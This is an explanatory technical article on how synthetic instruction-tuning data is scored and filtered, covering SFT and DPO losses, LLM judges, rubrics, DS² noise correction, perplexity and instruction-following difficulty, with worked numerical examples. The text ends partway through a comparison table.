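# Judging the quality of synthetic instruction data: automatic scores, human preference and fine-tuning results

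## What synthetic instruction data is and what quality can mean

Synthetic instruction data is training material, written wholly or partly by a language model, that developers use to fine-tune a model to answer requests. The term covers instructions, responses, whole dialogues, and labels that record which of two responses is better. A base model, which has had only its first training on a large body of text, can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training, turns it into an assistant. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, once depended on people to write the fine-tuning data. According to *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of a chapter in *The RLHF Book*, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction tuning, though people remain important for the hardest tasks and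 for establishing which answers are correct.

### Examples, dialogues and preference pairs

Synthetic instruction data consists of examples, each pairing one instruction with its response. The instruction might be "Convert 68 °F to Celsius and show the working", and the response "Subtract 32 to get 36, then multiply by 5/9 to get 20 °C". One model may write both, or one may write the instruction and another the response. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) created coding data for an open model family by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write programming problems and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the solutions.

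An example can also be a dialogue with several turns. If the user goes on to ask for the same temperature in kelvin and the assistant answers 293.15, the two questions and two answers together make one example. A model can also write the user's turns. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write both sides of the conversation. They prompted it to open as a randomly drawn persona, then prompted it again at each change of speaker. In one dialogue from the paper, the user wonders whether the benefits of digital platforms outweigh the drawbacks, and the assistant acknowledges the worries about privacy and misinformation and recommends a balance.

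A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For the temperature question, the rejected response might subtract 32 and stop, giving 36 °C. Banerjee and colleagues sampled the same model twice for the final assistant turn to get two candidates. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the candidates 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote decided which was labelled chosen. People supplied the prompts and a sample conversation to show the format.

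### How a model learns from them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the responses in a set of examples. The model reads the instruction and gives a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that those probabilities rise. For a dataset *D* of instructions *x* and responses *y*, training minimises the loss

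$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the whole response, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. Developers commonly count only the assistant's words. In the recipe that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, published for Amazon, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens enter the loss. SFT pulls the model towards whatever response the example contains, mistakes included.

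Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs instead. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it as a simpler replacement for a two-step procedure that first trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. DPO normally starts from a model that has gone through SFT, keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference, and minimises

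$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one, and *g<sub>w</sub>* and *g<sub>l</sub>* are the gains in their log-probabilities since training began. π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy, and β controls how far the model may drift from it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the inner bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value Banerjee and colleagues use, the loss falls to 0.31 when the bracket reaches 10. By then the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. Because a response's probability is a product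 over all its tokens, small changes per token can produce a ratio this large.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it also falls if the rejected response becomes less likely while the chosen one stays equally likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. But once a model has learned to rank two responses correctly, a pair with the wrong label counts as an error and gets extra weight.

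### Model judges, reward models and win rates

A model judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade a response or pick the better of two. Its instructions are ordinary text. In their helpfulness prompt, Banerjee and colleagues describe what a good reply does, show two candidates, and ask for the ranking that most people would give, with a short reason.

A reward model gives each response a single score, and developers train it on preference pairs. In the usual design, the logistic function turns the difference between two responses' scores into the predicted probability that people prefer the first. Because this training compares only responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. This matters when sorting a dataset by reward, because preference pairs alone don't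 put scores for different prompts on the same scale. A poem that scores 4.1 is not necessarily a better response than a proof that scores 3.8.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge, human or machine, prefers a model's response to a reference response. Banerjee and colleagues compute it on 2,048 prompts kept out of training, with gpt-oss-20b as judge and the order of the two responses randomised. A win rate of 60% means little without knowing the judge and the source of the reference responses. The win rate also measures a trained model, whereas a judge's grade on an example measures the data. Researchers often use model judges for both, and if the two judges share a preference, a dataset that suits it would score well on both measures.

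### From seed tasks to open recipes

Open fine-tuning projects turned to model-written data because human-written instructions were expensive and narrow in range. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by the model, asked it for new ones, and dropped any whose wording overlapped too much with an existing instruction. Repeating this produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

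A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford made the method cheap with *Alpaca*. They generated 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500 and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for less than $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

Within the year, researchers were also using models to generate dialogues and preference labels. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the UltraChat dataset by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as user and one as assistant. They collected about 1.5 million dialogues. The copy playing the user repeatedly started acting as the assistant, so they added prompts that gave it a personality. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan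 and colleagues (2023) produced preference data with GPT-4 instead of human annotators, using it to score four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) generated instruction data without even seed tasks. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the formatting marks that come before a user's message, and the model continued the text by writing a user's question. They then gave the question back to the model to answer, and produced four million pairs this way. Later that year, Lambert and colleagues combined synthetic and human-written prompts to train Tülu 3. Of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT data, about 285,000 are new ones that GPT-4o wrote from personas. Others come from annotators, real users' chats and older public datasets, some of which are also synthetic. They used a further 354,192 preference pairs for DPO.

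Later recipes are larger. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every dataset, checkpoint and line of training code behind their models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the fine-tuning stages, gives their size as 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets into 9.01 million SFT examples without commissioning new human annotation or regenerating any responses. Many of the responses come from earlier open models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic recipe with a single training stage and announces a planned release of the whole corpus. A builder can now assemble millions of examples without having seen how they were made, and so must judge them from the examples themselves.

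### Three meanings of quality

"Quality" may mean that a model judge or reward model scores the data highly, that people prefer its responses to others, or that a model improves when fine-tuned on it (the data's training utility). *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of preparing training data, uses the word only in the last sense. It defines quality as the score of a given base model on given tests after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the dataset, so a dataset's quality depends on the model and the tests.

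Results that Lambert and colleagues report for models of 8 billion parameters show how much the choice of test matters. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by win rate, a Magpie model scored 49.0 and the finished Tülu 3 model scored 34.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Magpie model scored 5.1 and Tülu 3 scored 43.7. The two models differ in more than their data, and Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in the comparison reflect formatting failures or repetitive output. Even so, a builder who looked only at the chat benchmark would rank the two recipes wrongly for mathematics.

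The temperature example can be good in one sense of quality and poor in another. Its answer is correct, clear and short, so a competent judge would rate it highly and most people would be content with it. But a model that already converts temperatures well would learn little from it. If the model would have written nearly the same words, it gives the response a high probability, so the SFT loss is close to zero and training on the example changes almost nothing. If it would have given the right answer in other words, the loss is larger, but training mainly changes the phrasing. The same example might teach a weaker model a lot.

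To account for what the base model can already do, Xu and colleagues take the reward for the response in the dataset and subtract the reward that the same reward model gives to the base model's own response. A difference near zero indicates that the base model already answers the instruction about as well. The subtraction also removes any constant specific to the prompt, which makes the differences easier to compare across prompts than raw rewards. The result is still a reward model's estimate, and Xu and colleagues claim only that examples with a positive difference could help training. Chang and colleagues apply a similar idea in their reinforcement-learning stages, where they drop prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves.

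Data that gets poor marks can also be very useful for fine-tuning. Self-Instruct reports that when one author checked 200 of the generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. A strict grader would have thrown out nearly half, yet fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score by 33 points. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, and Wang and colleagues argue that even a partly wrong answer in the right format could guide it. A similar gain is unlikely with a current base model, which may have been trained on plenty of instruction data before fine-tuning.

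Some faults are visible only across many examples. Banerjee and colleagues found that their generator reused a few stock openings whatever persona it received. Each of these dialogues can pass inspection on its own, but a thousand of them add little to the first. The team discarded dialogues with overused five-word sequences, which, along with other cleaning steps, cut about 214,500 candidate conversations to about 105,000. Synthetic data can also make results worse, as it did in many of Liang and colleagues' comparisons when they added model-written domain material to a general instruction set.

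### Why builders cannot simply check

A dataset builder with unlimited time would read every example and test every candidate dataset by training a model on it. At a minute per example, one person working full-time would need nearly eight years (about 15,600 hours) to read the SFT data for Tülu 3 and about 75 years to read the Rufus-Air mixture.

Testing data by training a model on it also takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on 512 GPUs. Banerjee and colleagues used roughly 9,650 GPU-hours, even though their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and they updated only a small set of added parameters. Trying ten filtering rules on two base models takes twenty fine-tuning runs, and more if each needs repeating to separate a real gain from chance. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days on the fine-tuning stages of their largest model, partly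 because they ran each stage several times with different settings.

Automatic scores are far cheaper than human labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that writing their helpfulness conversations cost about $16 and judging them about $1,053, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. That comes to roughly one cent per finished pair, against their estimate of $1.30 for a human-labelled one. At these prices, a builder can score everything but can afford to train on only a few candidate subsets, so errors in the scores may reach the final model undetected.

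## Grading examples and dialogues with a language model

To grade a dataset with a language model, a builder writes one prompt template, inserts each example into it, extracts a score from each reply and keeps the examples whose scores meet a threshold. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the 52,002 Alpaca examples, and later work still uses its filter as a baseline.

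### From prompt to subset

Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT as the grader. Their prompt contains the instruction, any extra input and the response, and asks ChatGPT to rate one named property from 0 to 5. They chose accuracy as the property. ChatGPT must give only the score on the first line, then an explanation.

Putting the score before the explanation makes parsing easy, since a program has to read only one line. But a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot change it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024), models graded conversations more accurately when they analysed the conversation before giving a label.

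The retained subset *S* of a dataset *D* is

$$S = \{x \in D : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

where *G*(*x*) is the grade of example *x* and τ is the threshold. Chen and colleagues looked at the histogram of grades and set τ at 4.5, which kept 9,229 examples, or 18%. When they tried 4.0 instead, they kept about 39,000. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, so some 30,000 examples, more than half of the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. A builder who wanted the best 20,000 could not have found them from these grades. Claude 2, which the team tried as a second grader, gave only whole points.

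The same threshold can also keep different shares of different datasets. At 4.5, the filter kept 2,996 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand. It kept 13,721 of the Alpaca examples, about a quarter, when GPT-4 had written the answers instead of the weaker text-davinci-003. A builder therefore has to recheck the histogram for each new dataset and each new grader.

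The grader also scores each example without regard to what else is in the subset. Chen and colleagues used keywords such as "Python" and "Java" to find 718 coding examples in Alpaca. The filter had kept 85 of these, or 12%, compared with 18% of all examples. The researchers blame this loss for their model's failure to improve on coding.

### What a threshold does to purity and size

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 examples are sound and 4,000 are faulty, and a judge keeps 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones. It keeps 5,400 sound examples and 1,600 faulty ones, which raises the share of sound examples from 60% to 77%. The 3,000 examples it discards include 600 sound ones.

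A stricter threshold keeps fewer sound examples and fewer faulty ones. Its effect on purity, the share of the subset that is sound, depends on how much faster the faulty examples drop out. The rates below are invented to show the range of possible effects.

| Threshold | Sound kept | Faulty kept | Subset size | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Lenient: keeps 90% of sound, 40% of faulty | 5,400 | 1,600 | 7,000 | 77% |
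| Stricter: 60% and 10% | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 | 90% |
| Very strict: 30% and 2% | 1,800 | 80 | 1,880 | 96% |
| Stricter, but no more discerning: 45% and 20% | 2,700 | 800 | 3,500 | 77% |

Before filtering, the odds that an example is sound are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Filtering multiplies these odds by the ratio of the keep rate for sound examples to the keep rate for faulty ones. For the lenient threshold that ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, so the odds become 3.375, which means 77% of the kept examples are sound. The ratio is still 2.25 in the last row of the table, so the builder has discarded another 3,500 examples without raising that percentage. This happens because above the lenient threshold, this judge's grades no longer separate sound examples from faulty ones.

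The same judge is less useful on better data. If 9,000 of the 10,000 examples were sound, the judge would raise the share of sound examples from 90% to 95%, but 900 of the 1,500 examples it discarded would be sound. When the data comes from a strong recent model, most of what a filter removes may be sound.

The grades alone aren't enough to estimate any of these rates. The simplest method is to check a random sample from each side of the threshold by hand. With 200 examples from the kept side, an estimate of 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

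### Spreading the scores out

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tried to get finer grades from the same ChatGPT. Their method, DEITA, scores an instruction's complexity and a response's quality separately. When ChatGPT graded one item at a time, it gave high and nearly equal scores. Four versions of a request for a birthday wish, ranging from one plain sentence to a long paragraph of conditions, scored 8, 8, 7 and 8 for complexity.

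So they had the grader compare versions of the same instruction. ChatGPT rewrote the instruction in each of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times, each time making it harder by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones or requiring more reasoning steps. It then ranked and scored all six versions together in one prompt. The four birthday requests now scored 1, 2, 4 and 6. To grade quality, they did the same with responses, which ChatGPT rewrote to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed.

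Liu and colleagues used these scores to train two small graders, both built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. One predicts complexity from the instruction, and the other predicts quality from the instruction and response together. The team ranks a pool of examples by the product of the two scores, then selects from the top down, skipping examples that add too little variety. The small graders could score a pool of 300,000 examples, whereas the team had found ChatGPT too expensive to run on more than 50,000.

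The scores do spread out, but it is less clear that the differences reflect difficulty or quality. In the birthday case, "animals" becomes "a particular species of fauna", which makes the request wordier but no harder. In another case, ChatGPT wrote successively longer answers to a request for the title of a book about a political movement. The answers all got 4.5 when graded singly but 2, 3, 4 and 5 when graded together, although the later ones mostly add praise for the book. A grader trained on such rankings could easily learn to reward length, a known bias of model judges.

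In *TACOS*, He, Yu and colleagues (2025) compare real examples with each other instead of with rewritten versions of themselves. They argue that a grader looking at one example has no reference point, so its standard drifts and its scores come out too high.

1. GPT-4o tags each example with the intentions behind it. On Alpaca this produced about 50,000 different tags, which the team reduced to fewer than 6,000 by dropping rare ones and merging related ones.
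2. A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar tags.
3. Within each cluster, GPT-4 reads two examples side by side and gives each a score from 1 to 100 with a short comment. The two then swap places and GPT-4 scores them again, to offset any preference for the first or second position.
4. The highest-scoring examples, 1,000 in the main experiments, form the training set.

To test each part of the method, He and colleagues removed it, trained a model on the resulting subset and had GPT-4 judge that model's answers against those of the full version. Against the version without pairwise comparison, the full version won 1,345 of 2,060 times and lost 546. Against the version that kept pairwise comparison but shrank the scale to 1–10, it won 1,586 times and lost 199. The width of the scale therefore mattered more than the comparison, even though the method is named after the comparison.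 Ties may explain this, because selecting 1,000 of 52,000 examples means taking the top 2%, and on a ten-point scale far more than 2% may share the top score, which leaves the choice among them to chance. The ablation covers one base model and one dataset, and GPT-4 both graded the data and judged the results.

An example's pairwise score also depends on the example it is compared with. A mediocre example scores well against a bad one, and a cluster of only weak examples still has a winner.

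### Correcting the scores with an error matrix

Another approach is to estimate how noisy the grades are. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called DS², described in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*. They graded about 300,000 examples from five public datasets with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They prompted the models to give marks from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, plus an overall mark, and to avoid clustering around one score. They then merged the overall marks from 1 to 4 into one class and 9 and 10 into another, which left six classes, numbered 0 to 5.

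The grading errors are easy to recognise. In one example, the question is which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response is that he was not shot. The model graded this response 5, and a human graded it 1. In another example, GPT-4o-mini gave a 1 to a correct calculation of 15% of 100 and a 3 to a correct calculation of 15% of 500.

DS² describes such errors with a transition matrix *T*, in which each entry is the probability that an example whose true score is *i* receives the grade *j*:

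$$T_{ij} = P(\text{grade} = j \mid \text{true score} = i)$$

A perfect grader's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, so Pang and colleagues estimate the matrix from how often similar examples get the same grade. They represent each example as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and find its two nearest neighbours. They assume that all three examples have the same true score and that the grader's errors on them are independent.

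The judge from the purity example shows how this works with only two grades, keep and discard. Let *p* be the share of sound examples, *a* the rate at which the judge keeps sound ones and *b* the rate at which it keeps faulty ones. A builder who knows none of these can still count how often the judge keeps one example, both members of a neighbouring pair, and all three members of a neighbouring trio:

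$$\begin{aligned} p\,a + (1-p)\,b &= 0.70 \\ p\,a^2 + (1-p)\,b^2 &= 0.55 \\ p\,a^3 + (1-p)\,b^3 &= 0.463 \end{aligned}$$

If the judge keeps more sound examples than faulty ones, the three equations have only one solution, *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, which are the rates in the example. A judge that kept 70% of everything at random would instead give 0.70, 0.49 and 0.343.

Bayes' rule then gives the number of wrong grades among the 7,000 kept examples:

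$$7{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.7}\right) = 1{,}600$$

This is the right number, but it does not show which 1,600 examples are misgraded. To find them, DS² ranks the examples with a given grade by how well that grade agrees with their neighbours' grades. It treats those that agree least as misgraded and gives them the most common grade among their neighbours. On its own, this correction would pull many high grades down towards 3, the most common grade overall, so Pang and colleagues add a confidence limit to restrain it.

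Pang and colleagues estimate that most of GPT-4o-mini's wrong grades are off by a single point, while the Llama and Mistral graders make larger errors. After correction, more examples had an average gap of at most one point between their grade and their two neighbours' grades. The share rose from 81% to 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 58% to 78.8% for Llama. They take the rise as support for their assumption about neighbours, but copying grades from neighbours will bring the grades closer whether or not the new ones are right. A better sign is that models trained on the corrected selections averaged 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on five benchmarks, a small gain that appeared with all three graders.

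The assumption about neighbours is weakest where correctness matters most. "15% of 500 is 75" and "15% of 500 is 80" have nearly the same embedding, but only the first is true. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their grades also cover rarity and informativeness, which vary less between near-identical texts. The independence assumption is also doubtful. DS² can remove scattered errors but not a consistent bias. If a grader overrates every example on some topic, the neighbours will all have the same inflated grade, and the method will treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

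### Grading against a rubric

A grader asked for a single overall grade has to decide what matters. With a rubric, the grader applies weighted criteria written in advance for that particular prompt. In 2025 researchers used rubrics mainly to evaluate models and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses rubrics written by experts. By 2026 developers were also using rubrics to choose fine-tuning data.

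In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models separately draft criteria, each given a reference answer so that the criteria fit what real answers contain, and another step merges their lists. A model then uses two of the best answers to add criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. For example, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a criterion about edge cases and running time. Writing and medical prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average.

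A grader then decides yes or no on each criterion. Simple rules check things like word counts, and a language model checks the rest. With weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and decisions *b<sub>i</sub>* of 1 or 0, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for converting 68 °F to Celsius with working might give 5 points for the answer 20, 2 for subtracting 32, 2 for multiplying by 5/9 and 1 for stating the unit. A response that stops at 36 °C gets 3 points out of 10, or 0.3. A bare "20 °C" gets 0.6. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each prompt. They kept the best one if it scored above 0.6, which neither of these responses does, and otherwise dropped the prompt. This gave them 30,000 SFT examples.

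Narrow questions are easier to grade reliably. Li and colleagues compared the judgments of different-sized graders with those of people on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter grader reached 0.58 and a 30-billion-parameter one 0.74, while still larger models ranged up to 0.80. These figures measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criterion is the right one. The choice of criteria also affects results. When the team kept the questions of an earlier rubric dataset and regenerated only the rubrics, a model trained on the new rubrics by reinforcement learning scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 for the original rubrics.

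The team uses only positive criteria, because graders were inaccurate on criteria that subtract points for mistakes. An answer can therefore meet every criterion, add dangerous advice and lose no points, unless a criterion covers that advice. Rubrics also require a lot of grading. Scoring six answers on 30 criteria takes 180 decisions for one finished example.

When an agent completes a task over many steps, a rubric can grade the process as well as the result. *SkillCoach* (2026) filters records of agents' work by whether the agent chose suitable skills, followed the key steps, combined skills properly and reflected on their use, and compares this with a filter based only on the final outcome. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study of software agents in which choosing records by rubric clearly beat choosing them by final test score.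 *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses a trained critic to select pieces of real coding sessions, and this selection beat a random one of the same size. Selecting by whether the agent's code had survived in the project did better still, so the critic could be improved where real outcomes are available.

### Grading dialogues

A language model can grade each assistant turn in a dialogue, with the earlier conversation as context, or grade the whole conversation. Grading each turn shows where a fault lies, but the builder has to combine the turn grades into one number to rank dialogues against each other. Grading the whole conversation can pick up faults that no single turn contains, such as repeating the same advice three times.

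Liu and colleagues add up the turn scores, which favours long conversations. If one dialogue has four turns scoring 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another has two turns scoring 4 each, the sum ranks the first higher (16 to 8), the mean ties them at 4, and the minimum ranks the second higher (4 to 1). There is a good case for using the minimum for SFT, because training normally covers every assistant turn, including the bad one. Cutting the dialogue just before the faulty turn, or leaving that turn out of the loss, wastes less data than discarding the whole dialogue. Leaving the turn out of the loss works only if later turns do not build on the mistake.

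Jia and colleagues compared language models' grades for whole dialogues with human ratings from 1 to 5. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades put the dialogues in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Amazon's internal data, versions of Alpaca with 7 and 13 billion parameters reached 0.47 and 0.48 without training for the task. The original LLaMA models, which had no instruction tuning, had correlations near zero at every size. Fine-tuning the smaller Alpaca on human-rated dialogues raised its correlation to 0.61 with a small training set and 0.64 with a larger one.

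A 7-billion-parameter Falcon model did much worse on four public collections, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.34. Showing it a few rated dialogues often helped, but not on the collection with the longest conversations, which average 26.7 turns. Jia and colleagues suspect that the prompt became too long for the model. All of these models are far weaker than today's, so the results probably understate what a current grader can do. The dialogues came from assistants for tasks such as booking and recommendation, so the results may not carry over to open-ended synthetic chat. The gain from fine-tuning is more useful, because it suggests that a few thousand human ratings could improve a grader for a particular kind of dialogue.

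The paper also describes a way to get finer grades from a coarse scale. The method averages the most likely scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single score the model writes. If a model gives probability 0.5 to a 4, 0.3 to a 5 and 0.2 to a 3, the grade is 4.1. This would break up ties like the one among the 30,000 Alpaca examples that scored 4.0.

Synthetic dialogues also need a check on whether the simulated user behaves like a person. Ding and colleagues saw their simulated user slip into the assistant's role, and Banerjee and colleagues saw theirs reuse a few stock openings. A grader can look for a user who has switched roles by reading the user's turns alongside the persona and noting any that answer questions instead of asking them. To catch repeated openings, a builder has to compare them across the dataset.

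The second check is whether later turns are consistent with earlier ones. If the assistant converts 68 °F to 20 °C and then gives the same temperature as 295 K, the second answer looks plausible alone but contradicts the first. A grader is more likely to catch this if the prompt tells it to list the facts and user requirements from earlier turns, then check each new answer against the list. Neither check seems to have a published comparison with human ratings like the one for overall dialogue quality, so anyone who relies on them should read a sample of both flagged and unflagged dialogues.

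### Rewriting low-scoring examples

Examples with low grades do not have to be deleted. When the grading prompt rewards rarity and complexity, many low-scoring examples are correct but trivial. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, gave a 1 to an example that asks for any colour of the rainbow and answers "Purple". In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues try to make such examples more useful by merging them.

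They graded the same five datasets that Pang and colleagues had used, corrected the grades with DS² and set aside the examples that scored 0 to 2. From these they removed examples that depend on their exact format, such as code and tables, which left 123,786. They grouped near-duplicates, picked representatives from each group and gave these to GPT-4o-mini in pairs to combine into new examples. The model first judges how closely the two subjects are related, and rules then assign three of nine merging strategies. They use a prompt to check whether the new example covers the key terms of its sources, poses a clear question with enough context and answers it directly. Each failed check triggers a fixed repair instruction, with at most three attempts. A second round of checks and repairs covers only the answer.

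The result was 54,888 examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models and report these averages over five benchmarks for two of them, with the spread over two training runs where they had two:

| Training data | Examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring examples, unchanged | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low-scoring examples, each rewritten alone | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
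| Low-scoring examples, merged without checks and repairs | 54,888 | 45.6 ± 0.3 | 51.9 ± 0.6 |
| Low-scoring examples, merged with checks and repairs | 54,888 | 52.2 ± 0.9 | 57.4 ± 0.3 |
| High-scoring examples | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| All examples | 300,932 | 48.7 ± 2.6 | 56.8 ± 1.3 |

Merging alone barely changed the results, while the analysis, checks and repairs added about six points. The rewritten examples' lead over the high-scoring ones is less secure because it depends largely on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the two Mistral runs differed widely. Over the other four benchmarks, the high-scoring examples are level with the rewritten ones on Mistral (53.1 to 52.9), and the full dataset is slightly ahead of the rewritten examples on Llama (60.8 to 59.9). Merging also changes the mix of tasks, and Yang and colleagues say they cannot credit the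 gains to better individual examples alone.

They also checked 30 of the new examples by hand against their sources, after the model that wrote the examples had run two rounds of automatic checks on them. The question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful and consistent in only 18, and 14 passed all five criteria. Because the sample is small, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

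## Scores from model probabilities, length and embeddings

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to each token of an example. Scores based on these probabilities, or on response length, embeddings or gradients, don't require prompting a model to grade the data. They also vary continuously, so they don't leave 30,000 examples tied at 4.0, but none of them measure whether a response is true.

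### Perplexity

The most basic of these scores takes an instruction *x*, its response *y* of *N* tokens and a model, and returns the perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. High perplexity might mean that the model has something to learn from the example, and low perplexity might mean that the text is clean and familiar, so it is not obvious how a builder should use the score.

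Selecting for high perplexity works badly. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca examples with the highest loss, and the resulting model was clearly worse than one trained on all of Alpaca. They point out that a high loss may come from the answer's own wording. For example, a rare surname or a typing error is hard to predict whatever the question was.

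Six months later, the same team tested perplexity again in *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-2's perplexity to select 5% of Alpaca, then had GPT-4 compare a model trained on that subset with one trained on the full dataset. Their winning score is the subset model's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1, so a score of 1 means the two models are level. The perplexity subset scored 0.261, so its model lost at least 74% of the comparisons. A random 5% scored 0.936.

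A response can have low perplexity and still be false. A small model may assign "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as high a probability as the correct answer, because the sentence is fluent and repeats a common mistake.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to cancel out the effect of wording. In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues compute the average loss per token on the response twice, with the instruction and without it, and divide:

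$$\text{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

A value near 0 means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, and a value near 1 means that it hardly helps. A value above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction and response do not match, and discard the example. They keep the highest-scoring of the remaining examples. They assume that a model has learned most of its knowledge before fine-tuning, so it gains most from instructions that it cannot yet turn into the expected response.

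*Superfiltering* keeps the name but divides perplexities instead of losses:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = \exp\big(L(y \mid x) - L(y)\big)$$

The first formula measures the proportional drop in loss and the second depends only on the absolute drop, so they can rank the same examples in opposite orders. With invented losses:

| | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
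|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

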